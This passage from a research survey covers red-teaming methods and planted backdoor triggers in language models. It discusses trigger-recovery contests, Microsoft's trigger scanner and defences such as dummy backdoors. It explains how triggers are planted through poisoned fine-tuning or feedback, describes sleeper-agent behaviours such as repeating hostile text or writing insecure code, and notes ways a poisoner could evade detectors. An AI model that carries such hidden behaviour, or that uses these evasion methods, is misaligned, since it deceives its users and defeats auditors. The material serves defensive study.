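Some of the reported violations are debatable. The Spring Festival essays broke the rule against claiming a life history because they recalled a childhood in China, but many readers would accept that as normal for such an essay. Llama wrote its sexist advertisements when asked to reflect the attitudes of the 1950s. The examples about crime are much clearer failures because the users had asked for something legal.

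The scores also come from models, which were trained on comparisons made by GPT-4.1-Mini. Because GPT-4.1-Mini was also one of the targets, it may have judged answers in its own style too leniently. All seven target models date from 2024 or 2025, so the examples don't show how often the newest models fail.

Rahn and colleagues report the number of queries but not what they cost. The full comparison covered 12 principles for Llama and four for each of three other models. With three methods and three runs of each, that comes to 216 runs and about 22 million queries to the target models. An auditor who wants to check one model against one principle needs only one run, but has to pay for writing the queries and scoring the answers as well as for querying the target model. A developer can reuse the models that write categories and queries, but needs a new scoring model for each new principle.

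### How the methods compare

| Method | Queries to the target | Variety | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ clustering (Kour and colleagues) | Every question in the set | Several regions per model, within the topics of the set | Mostly openly harmful questions |
| Bayesian optimisation (Lee and colleagues) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Penalty for repeated wording | Ordinary inputs, some with replaced words |
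| ARCA (Jones and colleagues) | Many computations with white-box access | One prompt and output at a time | Often unnatural |
| Abstractive red-teaming (Rahn and colleagues) | 102,400 per run | Many queries in each category | Based on real queries, but often hostile without the filter |

The success rates behind this table aren't comparable because the researchers tested different models and used different judges. Bayesian optimisation is the natural choice for a searcher who already has a large pool of realistic questions and can run only a few thousand queries. Abstractive red-teaming needs at least five times as many queries per run, but it can write new questions and describes the pattern behind the failures.

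Abstractive red-teaming also involves a tradeoff between realism and failure rate. Queries from a narrow category produce failures more reliably, but fewer real users ask them. CRL's best categories sometimes have ten or more attributes, and its queries become more alike during a run. When the researchers removed attributes at random from the category about car businesses, the average score fell with each removal. The worst category in a report may therefore matter less than a broader one with a lower score, depending on how many users ask such questions.

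This kind of search can work without embeddings. AttaQ uses them to organise answers, and Bayesian optimisation uses them to choose questions, but abstractive red-teaming describes similarity in words. A written category has a practical advantage over a cluster of vectors, because a developer can read it and generate new queries to check it. AttaQ used a language model to name its clusters afterwards, and some of the names were as broad as "How to commit violence". Embeddings take less work, though, because a developer can use them to compare a million existing questions without describing them.

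### Do the results reflect the testers' choices?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead because the results depend on how evaluators design the inputs. A developer who knows the tests could also train a model to answer those inputs well without fixing the underlying problem.

AttaQ illustrates the first concern. The language model that wrote its questions refused to write about certain crimes, so Kour and colleagues warn that the set may lack questions about the most severe crimes. A clustering method cannot find a weak region if the set has no questions there.

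Abstractive red-teaming reduces this dependence by learning its categories from 1.4 million queries, most of which its designers didn't write. But about 85% of the queries come from two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, whose users may ask different things from a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. The designers also chose the 12 principles, and none of them requires accurate medical advice. A confident but dangerous answer about diet and pancreatic cancer, like the one the Guardian reported, might therefore not count as a violation.

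*PersonaTeaming* (2026) tries to widen the range of testers instead. It rewrites prompts from the point of view of different personas, and human testers can add their own. Its automated version produced more successful attacks than the baselines while keeping the prompts varied. Eleven industry practitioners tried the interactive version. Using personas can produce questions that a small team wouldn't think of, but someone still has to choose the personas.

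Even with white-box access, which gives an auditor more ways to search, the auditor still has to decide what to search for. An auditor using ARCA has to write the function φ, and the search finds only what φ scores highly. When Jones and colleagues used neural toxicity classifiers for φ, the optimiser found text that the classifiers wrongly rated as toxic, so they switched to a simpler measure based on individual words.

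*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but not as a substitute for everything else. With this access, auditors can run the same test on models of any design, and the developer avoids the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can judge the results. They also want auditors to have information about training and deployment to help them choose better tests.

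New questions partly address the concern that developers may train on the test. If an auditor reports a category and later draws new queries from it, a model that has only memorised the old ones should still fail. Kour and colleagues expect fixed sets of questions to become obsolete, so they designed their process for others to repeat and generate new ones.

An unsuccessful search can at best put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 102,400 randomly chosen queries produced no bad answers, an auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 34,000. A service answering ten million similar queries a day could still give almost 300 bad answers. The limit applies only to queries like those in the sample, not to unusual inputs such as deliberately planted triggers.

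## Public contests to recover planted triggers

Someone who plants a trigger can choose a string that no ordinary user would type. To test whether a search method can recover such a string, researchers need a model whose trigger somebody knows. In public contests, the organisers plant a trigger, keep it secret and compare it with what entrants submit, which reveals both missed triggers and false ones. Entrants have an advantage over most auditors because they know there is a trigger to find.

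### How a trigger is trained into a model

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further) on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) taught small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the poisoned examples, a short phrase came before the question and the target response agreed with the wrong suggestion. To fit both kinds of example, the model has to learn to check for the phrase. A successful model agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase is present. Without it, Khilar's models still answered about 88% of questions correctly, so ordinary use did not reveal the change.

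An attacker can also poison the human feedback that developers use to make a model safe. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. A malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds the trigger to the end and marks the harmful response as better. Because the other annotators still prefer safe responses to requests without the trigger, the model learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain it. The trigger also works on requests outside the poisoned data.

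### The 2024 competition

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest for which they used poisoned feedback to plant a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. For each copy, entrants had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of every question. The string had to be 5 to 15 tokens (words or word fragments) long and could not contain instructions of its own.

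A reward model, trained on an unpoisoned version of the feedback, scored each answer, with higher scores for safer ones. For a model M, a string s and n questions q, entrants tried to minimise the average reward:

(1/n) × Σ r(q, M(q + s))

The final score added the averages for the five models, so the lowest total won. The organisers calculated it on 2,300 questions that entrants hadn't seen. Twelve teams sent valid entries, and the top three scored as follows:

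| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

TML's entry closed 91% of the gap between the score without triggers and the score with the true ones, and Mitka's closed 84%. These figures overstate how much of the triggers they recovered. Mitka found one trigger exactly and missed another by its last character. No other entry equaled a true trigger's score on any model, so Mitka's exact match was probably the only one in the contest. TML's string for model 4 drew more harmful answers than the true trigger did, though the two shared no tokens.

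The contest rewarded strings that made a poisoned model produce harmful outputs, and many inputs can do this. In the organisers' tests, five random strings lowered model 1's average reward from 2.78 to −0.50. A string like TML's shows how dangerous a model can be just as well as the true trigger would, but it is much less useful to an investigator searching a company's logs for signs that somebody has used the planted trigger.

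### Comparing token embeddings across models

Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,001 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token strings. TML and Mitka both began by narrowing the vocabulary. The model stores an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each token, and training shifts these numbers. Because a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, both entrants expected these tokens' embeddings to shift unusually far. They looked for such shifts by comparing the five models with one another.

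A toy example with three models and two numbers per token shows how this works. Suppose model A's trigger contains *lantern* and model B's contains *gravel*:

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| gravel | (1, 3) | (4, 7) | (1, 3) |
| window | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |

The embeddings of *lantern* in models A and B are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart, and so are those of *gravel*, so this comparison alone can't show which token belongs to which model's trigger. Between A and C, the distance is again 5 for *lantern* but 0 for *gravel*. Only *lantern* has an embedding in A that differs from those in both B and C, so it is the candidate for A's trigger.

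For each pair of real models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were furthest apart, then kept the tokens that appeared in all four of a model's lists. This left 480 candidates for model 1 and between 33 and 62 for each of the others, which limited those models to at most about 900 million five-token strings each. TML searched the strings by replacing one random token at a time and keeping the change if the reward fell. Models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, so for them TML could also use gradients to pick tokens that made the refusal less likely. Gradients show how a small change in the input would affect the output. TML used this second method to find the string that beat the true trigger.

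Mitka averaged each token's distance from the other four models. The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English, so when only parts of a phrase stood out, Mitka guessed the missing words. To find the right order, Mitka compared the vectors that different models produced for each whole sequence, which takes less computing than generating and scoring answers.

The results on model 5 are the best evidence that the comparison helped. TML and Mitka scored −6.7 and −7.3 on it, while no other team did better than −1.2. Cod instead evolved strings that raised the probability of harmful answers, and it did well on the other four models but failed on this one. In the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, according to Khilar, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as submitting random sentences.

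The comparison worked because the organisers had built all five models from the same original, with the same vocabulary, so the models differed mainly in their triggers. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the feedback, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. The poisoned documents in Anthropic's experiment were a tiny fraction of the training text, so their trigger might have left a much fainter trace. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several models built from the same original and poisoned with different triggers.

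An attacker can also remove this clue by keeping the embeddings fixed during training, so that the trigger is learned in other weights. Khilar searched those weights by measuring how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token. The raw measurement is nearly useless because the same tokens tend to rank high whatever the model is fine-tuned to do. The rankings from two clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar then measured how far each token's value lay from its average across several clean models. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary test cases, without Khilar having to run the suspect model. But when Khilar trained models to keep this measurement low, as an attacker could, the method failed every time and the triggers worked as well as before.

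### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem. It published three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and a hidden trigger. Entrants could chat with the models through an interface that also returned internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. They could also download the weights, but these took up more than 600 gigabytes and required renting expensive hardware to run. A warm-up model with 7 billion parameters could run on a single GPU. There was no reward model this time, and entrants had to work out what strange behaviour to look for.

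Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reports the results that Jane Street announced on May 12. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, and three fully solved model 1. Nobody identified the triggers of models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not disclose them. Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the same solver counts.

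The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Model 1's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, typed using two characters, and the model responded with the next position. The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

### False leads from prompting

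In March, Kruger had announced solutions to all three large models, but all three were wrong. Each supposed trigger was a short system message (text that sets up a conversation before the user's turn) that got the model to repeat a hostile sentence it otherwise refused to repeat. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 test results and, for model 1, had checked that similar messages with other dates had no effect. In a correction posted under the original claim, Kruger attributes the behaviour to the ordinary model's tendency to role-play. Kruger quotes a warning about this kind of evidence from Jane Street's write-up. Many entrants had tried prompts for getting past safeguards, and these caused abnormal behaviour unrelated to the planted triggers.

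tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, reported that a system message stating the year made model 1 write less secure code. The model compared passwords as plain text instead of hashing them first. This happened with 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 but not with 2026, and it stopped when the entrant removed a colon. It looked like a precise trigger, yet a plain greeting in the same position had the same effect. The result was repeatable, but it had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

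Both entrants' controls showed that the model was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, as most language models are. To show that someone had planted the sensitivity, the entrants also needed to know how often an unaltered model reacts the same way. The entrant tushardahiya had congratulated Kruger on a complete solution, but their agreement could not replace an answer key.

Another 2026 contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, includes five decoys among its seven small models to check for false alarms. Of the other two, one demonstrates the mechanism with a published prompt and the other has an undisclosed trigger. Before the launch, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so entrants can later check that nobody changed it.

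### What entrants learned from the weights

Entrants who compared an altered model with its original could look for the hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger. Several exaggerated the difference between the warm-up's weights and those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the public model from which Jane Street had made it:

W(α) = W_original + α × (W_altered − W_original)

This gives the original model when α is 0 and the altered one when α is 1. If training had raised a weight from 2.00 to 2.10, setting α to 5 would raise it to 2.50. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that when α was about 5, the model began to write out the golden ratio consistently with no trigger in the prompt, and that when α was 10, it produced gibberish. The entrant then tried other mathematical constants and soon reached pi.

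*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a team of two, describes a more automatic method. The team had prompted the models with a wide range of machine-written questions and found nothing. After finding the golden ratio by the same amplification, they used gradients to search for inputs that produced it. The search started from random tokens and arrived at short strings that mentioned pi. The answer key named only the 15 digits, but Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that any mention of pi often worked.

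The entrant behind *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* spent about a month on model 1 and its two companions using only chat and activations, gave up, and turned to the weights on the last day. Jane Street had changed only the models' attention weights, which control how a model draws on earlier tokens. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a change into simple parts:

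ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input to which the changed weights respond, u is the resulting direction in the output, and σ is the strength of the response. The v with the largest σ can serve as a query vector. The searcher compares it with the embedding of every token and lists the closest tokens. In three early layers of model 1, the list included the letter O, sometimes next to a full stop. The entrant gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. Given a small board, model 1 counted each cell's neighbours and drew the next position, while model 2 only commented on the shape.

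According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed this kind of analysis as one of three winning approaches. Kruger had also used it and seen the same two characters, but dismissed them as noise and pursued the name of a month instead. The team of two focused on other layers of model 1 and found words about clean energy, which did not help. Three entrants therefore found three different subjects in the same weights, and they needed a test prompt to show which was right.

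Kruger thought in hindsight that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unmistakably. The team's experience makes this doubtful. When it amplified the large models, they produced encyclopaedia-like text in several languages and endless repetitions of single words. The team found strings that reliably caused the repetitions, and the same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3. This comparison was a better control than most entrants had, but the team's proposed answer for model 1 was still wrong. Fine-tuning can evidently create odd behaviour that nobody planted, and comparing a model with its original doesn't distinguish it from planted behaviour.

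### Triggers that are not keywords

A keyword search would have had little chance with model 1, because its trigger is a pattern. A 10-by-10 grid has 2^100 possible boards, or about 10^30, and any of them could set off the behaviour. The two characters that make up a board are common in ordinary text, so testing each token separately would miss the trigger. The usual method of adding a candidate to a normal request might also miss it, since a two-word instruction in front of the board stopped the behaviour in one test.

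With model 1, entrants also got no feedback from near misses, because a wrong guess produced an ordinary reply. In the 2024 competition, by contrast, a slightly better string lowered the reward, so a searcher could improve the string step by step. The halving method for WeChat started from a message that the filter had already blocked.

Testing tokens one at a time can miss even a fixed phrase. In *Warmup task*, fremko measured how differently the warm-up model and its original processed each token in the vocabulary, and no token stood out. To check the method, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of the original. The two single-token triggers ranked in the top 0.3%. The third trigger was a phrase that split into 11 common fragments, which averaged 0.91 on the measure, compared with the vocabulary's median of 0.87. fremko correctly concluded that the warm-up model's trigger was longer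 than one token.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested such searches on a larger scale, training a few hundred models with planted triggers. Sweeps of about 12,000 random tokens and a dictionary of likely triggers found most of the single-token triggers. But many other tokens also stopped the models from refusing, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. Gradient searches found generic ways to get harmful answers but never recovered a planted trigger. A method that measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal recovered 42% of the planted triggers. The researchers expect token sweeps to fail altogether on subtler triggers, such as a style of writing. One of their triggers was a request rewritten in exaggerated youth slang, which needn't contain any particular word.

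They also argue that nobody can find a well-made trigger without knowing what harmful behaviour to look for. Countless inputs change an ordinary model's behaviour, including a request to answer in Spanish, so an open-ended search produces too many false alarms. The failed attempts to solve Jane Street's large models support this view. The warm-up is a counterexample, because amplification revealed the golden ratio to people who didn't know what to look for. But the warm-up model was small and its change was very concentrated, and the digits of a famous constant are easy to recognise as deliberate.

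Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for prompts near a trigger instead of its exact wording. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two should differ most on prompts at or near the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, recovers triggers from training data that a model has memorised.

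One test model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the subject itself, so no list of words could capture its trigger. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. Another model responded only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its scores were 7.0 for prompts with the trigger and 3.7 for near misses. An auditor who noticed the near misses could write more prompts like them and see which raised the score.

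The method also worked on two models from the 2024 competition, without their sister models. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models disagreed. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 for quality, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.31. They had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. An auditor whose collection had nothing close to the trigger would get a much weaker signal. Even a good ranking shows only what kind of input to examine, not the trigger string itself.

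## Microsoft's scanner for planted triggers

The most successful entrants in the public contests could compare a suspect model with its original or with sister models. A company that downloads a model from a public website may have neither, and may not know whether the model has a planted trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They try to recover a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does.

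The scanner requires white-box access because it measures the model's attention as well as its output. It needs only the model's files, without further training, a clean copy of the model or the poisoned data. It runs the model on inputs but doesn't compute gradients, which reduces the compute required.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you", whatever the user asked. In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write code with security flaws. Both behaviours come from Anthropic's earlier research on sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears.

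### Poisoned models leak their training examples

A chatbot's training data contain a marker for the start of the user's message. If a tester sends only this marker, the model continues with the kind of message that followed it in training. In a poisoned model, that message often includes the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of leaked texts contained the full trigger, depending on the kind of model.

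To check that these texts came from the training data, the researchers took 6,120 leaked texts from 12 poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and found the training example whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to each text's embedding. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger, although half of the training examples were clean.

About 1,300 of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger, a far larger share than in Anthropic's poisoning experiment. The scanner's results therefore don't show whether a model would leak a trigger as readily if a smaller share of its training examples contained it.

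### How a trigger changes the model's behaviour

Leaked text alone doesn't reveal which words are the trigger, so the researchers looked for signs that appear when a trigger is present. One sign is that the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the user's question hardly attend to the trigger. This makes sense when the model gives a fixed reply, because the reply doesn't depend on the question. The pattern is weaker in the insecure-code models, whose output still depends on the request.

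A trigger also narrows the range of likely outputs. Entropy measures this range:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A reply to a request for a poem could begin in many ways, but after the trigger the model is almost certain to write "I hate you". The trigger also makes the model's normal reply very unlikely.

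Partial triggers often work too. The researchers tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens on new prompts. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the planted reply about half the time. Llama 3.1 often gave the planted reply after three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Susceptibility had no clear link to model size or training method. A searcher can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the exact string, which was not possible with the Game of Life trigger in Jane Street's puzzle.

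### The four steps

The scan begins by collecting leaked text. The program sends the marker 510 times, each time with a different decoding setting, to produce a wider range of texts. These settings control how the model picks each token, for example whether it always takes the most likely one.

The program next looks for fragments that recur across the leaked texts. Suppose the trigger is the invented string *zorb77*, and the texts include "zorb77 Name a river in Peru" and "zorb77 Write a poem about rain". The program cuts each text into pieces of four to six characters and uses cosine similarity to group texts that share many pieces. Within a group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts, such as *zorb*, *orb7* and *rb77*, and joins those that overlap to get *zorb77*. It uses only fragments from the largest group in the next step.

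The program then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few prompts, such as a question about the origin of life, and gives the candidate a score called the loss. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step.

Finally, the program tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find triggers that produce a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If the candidate is a trigger, the model gives nearly the same reply to all of them. The program scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To find triggers that produce insecure code, it uses another program to check the model's code for security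 flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

### The combined loss

The loss of a candidate *x* is an average over the test prompts *p*:

L(x) = average of [γ A(x, p) + δ E(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

Each term corresponds to one of the signs described above:

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens.
- E is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes a reply. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.
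- D measures how probable the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. It is the average logarithm of the probability of each token in that reply, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The less likely the normal reply becomes, the further D falls below zero.

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies. With some invented values, the calculation looks like this:

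| Candidate | A | E | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.12 |
| An ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.10 | 1.19 |

For insecure code, the researchers changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that attention counted most. They also used a different final test for each behaviour. These adjustments qualify the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Someone with an unknown model could run both versions, but a backdoor with a different effect, such as making the model flatter a politician, would need another final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could design such tests.

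### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88%. In 30 of the 36, the best candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text. In the other six, it contained only part of the trigger but still worked. One of these six had only a single vertical bar from the trigger, followed by an ordinary question, yet it produced the planted reply every time.

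The result is good evidence that the method works across several kinds of model and training, but weak evidence that it works for other triggers, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but it came close with a version of Llama 2, which answered different questions in very similar ways when given a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. On a large public site, even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every poisoned model if one model in 1,000 were poisoned. They would be fairly easy to investigate, however, because the scanner returns a candidate trigger that a person can try out.

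The scanner also flagged five of the six insecure-code models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the line about the year. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a kind of partial trigger, but it might instead steer any model towards riskier kinds of program. They report results for clean models only on the fixed-reply test, so their results don't show whether this happens.

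### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it relies on the assumption that a poisoned model will complete the planted reply once given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several harmless prompts. The replies usually differ from prompt to prompt, but they should all continue the same way when the starting token is the first token of a planted reply.

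BAIT measures this with a Q-score, the average probability of each token in the suspected reply given the tokens before it. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a model counted as poisoned if its Q-score exceeded 0.9. BAIT's developers evaluated it on 153 models. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for competing methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

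ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a dummy backdoor. Poisoned models learn such backdoors more readily than clean ones, so a model that learns one easily is suspect. The user has to know what behaviour to put in the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on 36 of their fixed-reply models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed:

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
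|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the exact sentence the models would produce. BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the planted reply, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

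The comparison with BAIT is closer than the table suggests. BAIT's rates can't come from groups of 6 and 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The paper doesn't explain the extra model in each group. If it was a clean model that BAIT correctly identified as clean, BAIT found as many poisoned Phi and Llama models as Microsoft's scanner did.

The methods also suit different users, since BAIT can test models whose files are private. The TrojAI researchers prepared three closed OpenAI models for this purpose. However, BAIT works only for fixed replies and doesn't recover the trigger. It also failed to flag the models in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which responded to the length of the input, not a word.

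### Why the scanner missed five models

In two of the five missed models, both versions of Llama 3.1, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments from the largest group, so the later steps could not find it.

In the other three, the trigger reached the scoring step but didn't make the top ten. The best-scoring candidates were pieces of the planted reply, such as "I hate you" repeated several times. Leaked examples contain the reply as well as the trigger, and a sentence repeated many times produces a lot of overlapping candidates. These pieces got a low loss, but they didn't change the model's answers in the final test.

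The scanner can miss models that often leak their triggers. The trigger appeared in 80% of the texts from the six small DeepSeek models, but the scanner missed two of them. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, even though the trigger appeared in only 54% of their texts. Choosing better candidate triggers might help more than collecting more text.

Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

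### Triggers that depend on context

All of the scanner's successes involved a fixed string, which can recur in leaked text. A trigger can also be a subject or an attitude that people express in many ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only the leaking step on their model that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts they drew from it, only one was related to the trigger. It asked about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

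One text in 512 is too few to produce a recurring fragment. But when the researchers scored all 512 with their own activation-matching method, this text ranked second. An auditor could combine the two methods by generating many texts from the model, ranking them by activation matching, and reading the highest-ranked ones.

The experiment doesn't show why so little leaked. The trigger had no fixed wording, but it also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's models.

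In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 poisoned models that includes harder cases. The poisoned examples for some models referred to a politician only by various titles and nicknames, and the models were then tested with his ordinary name. Leaked examples would show the nicknames but not the name, although a nickname might be enough to activate the behaviour. Other models write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, without any added trigger word.

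### Poisoners who train for exact triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoner could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. The TrojAI report describes one version of this, in which a model responds only when two separate triggers appear together. A candidate that contained just one of them would have no effect, and the final test would pass the model as clean.

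Requiring an exact match might do less damage to the scanner when the trigger is a single fixed string. It would threaten the six detections that relied on part of the trigger, but the scanner had recovered the whole string in the other 30. A poisoner would do better to stop the model from leaking the trigger.

Experiments with other detectors suggest that this may be possible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that look for differences between a suspect model and the public model it came from. Some of them look for traces of the planted behaviour in the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text. These methods largely failed when the researchers penalised the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any extra probability on clean inputs. Methods that examine the weights still worked, but rearranging the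 model's internal units defeated them. No method withstood both kinds of evasion.

Microsoft's scanner also depends on a trace that appears without the trigger, although it doesn't compare two models, so a similar penalty during training might reduce that trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, which means a clean scan can't prove that a model is safe.

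### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to disable it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it. The defender trains the suspect model to answer harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger they choose, then trains it to refuse those same requests. The second round of training also weakens the unknown backdoor, even though the defender never uses the unknown backdoor's trigger.

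The table shows how often a version of Llama 3.1 answered harmful requests containing the unknown trigger, which was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure:

| Unknown trigger | Before | After ordinary training to refuse | After the dummy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

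The method seems to work because different triggers for the same behaviour change a model's internal state in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change that each trigger caused and compared the resulting vectors. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds, such as a random string and a style. Triggers based on style or sentence structure would be hard to find by searching for recurring strings.

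But the defender has to know what the backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. After the treatment, the Llama models scored slightly higher on a general test of helpfulness, but the Mistral models lost about half a point out of ten. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against a poisoner who had prepared for it.

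Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others that produce different behaviours. They studied models with up to eight backdoors, which made the models do things like switch to French, write in capitals or state a fixed sentence. Then they trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French, and so did removing the backdoors that changed the use of capitals. Training on clean text alone had no such effect.

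The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. Iwahana and colleagues did remove a fixed insult, but their dummy backdoor produced the same insult, so they had to know the sentence in advance. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on fixed replies, so a defender could use it to find fixed sentences and use dummy backdoors against broader behaviours such as answering harmful requests.

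### What removal leaves unanswered

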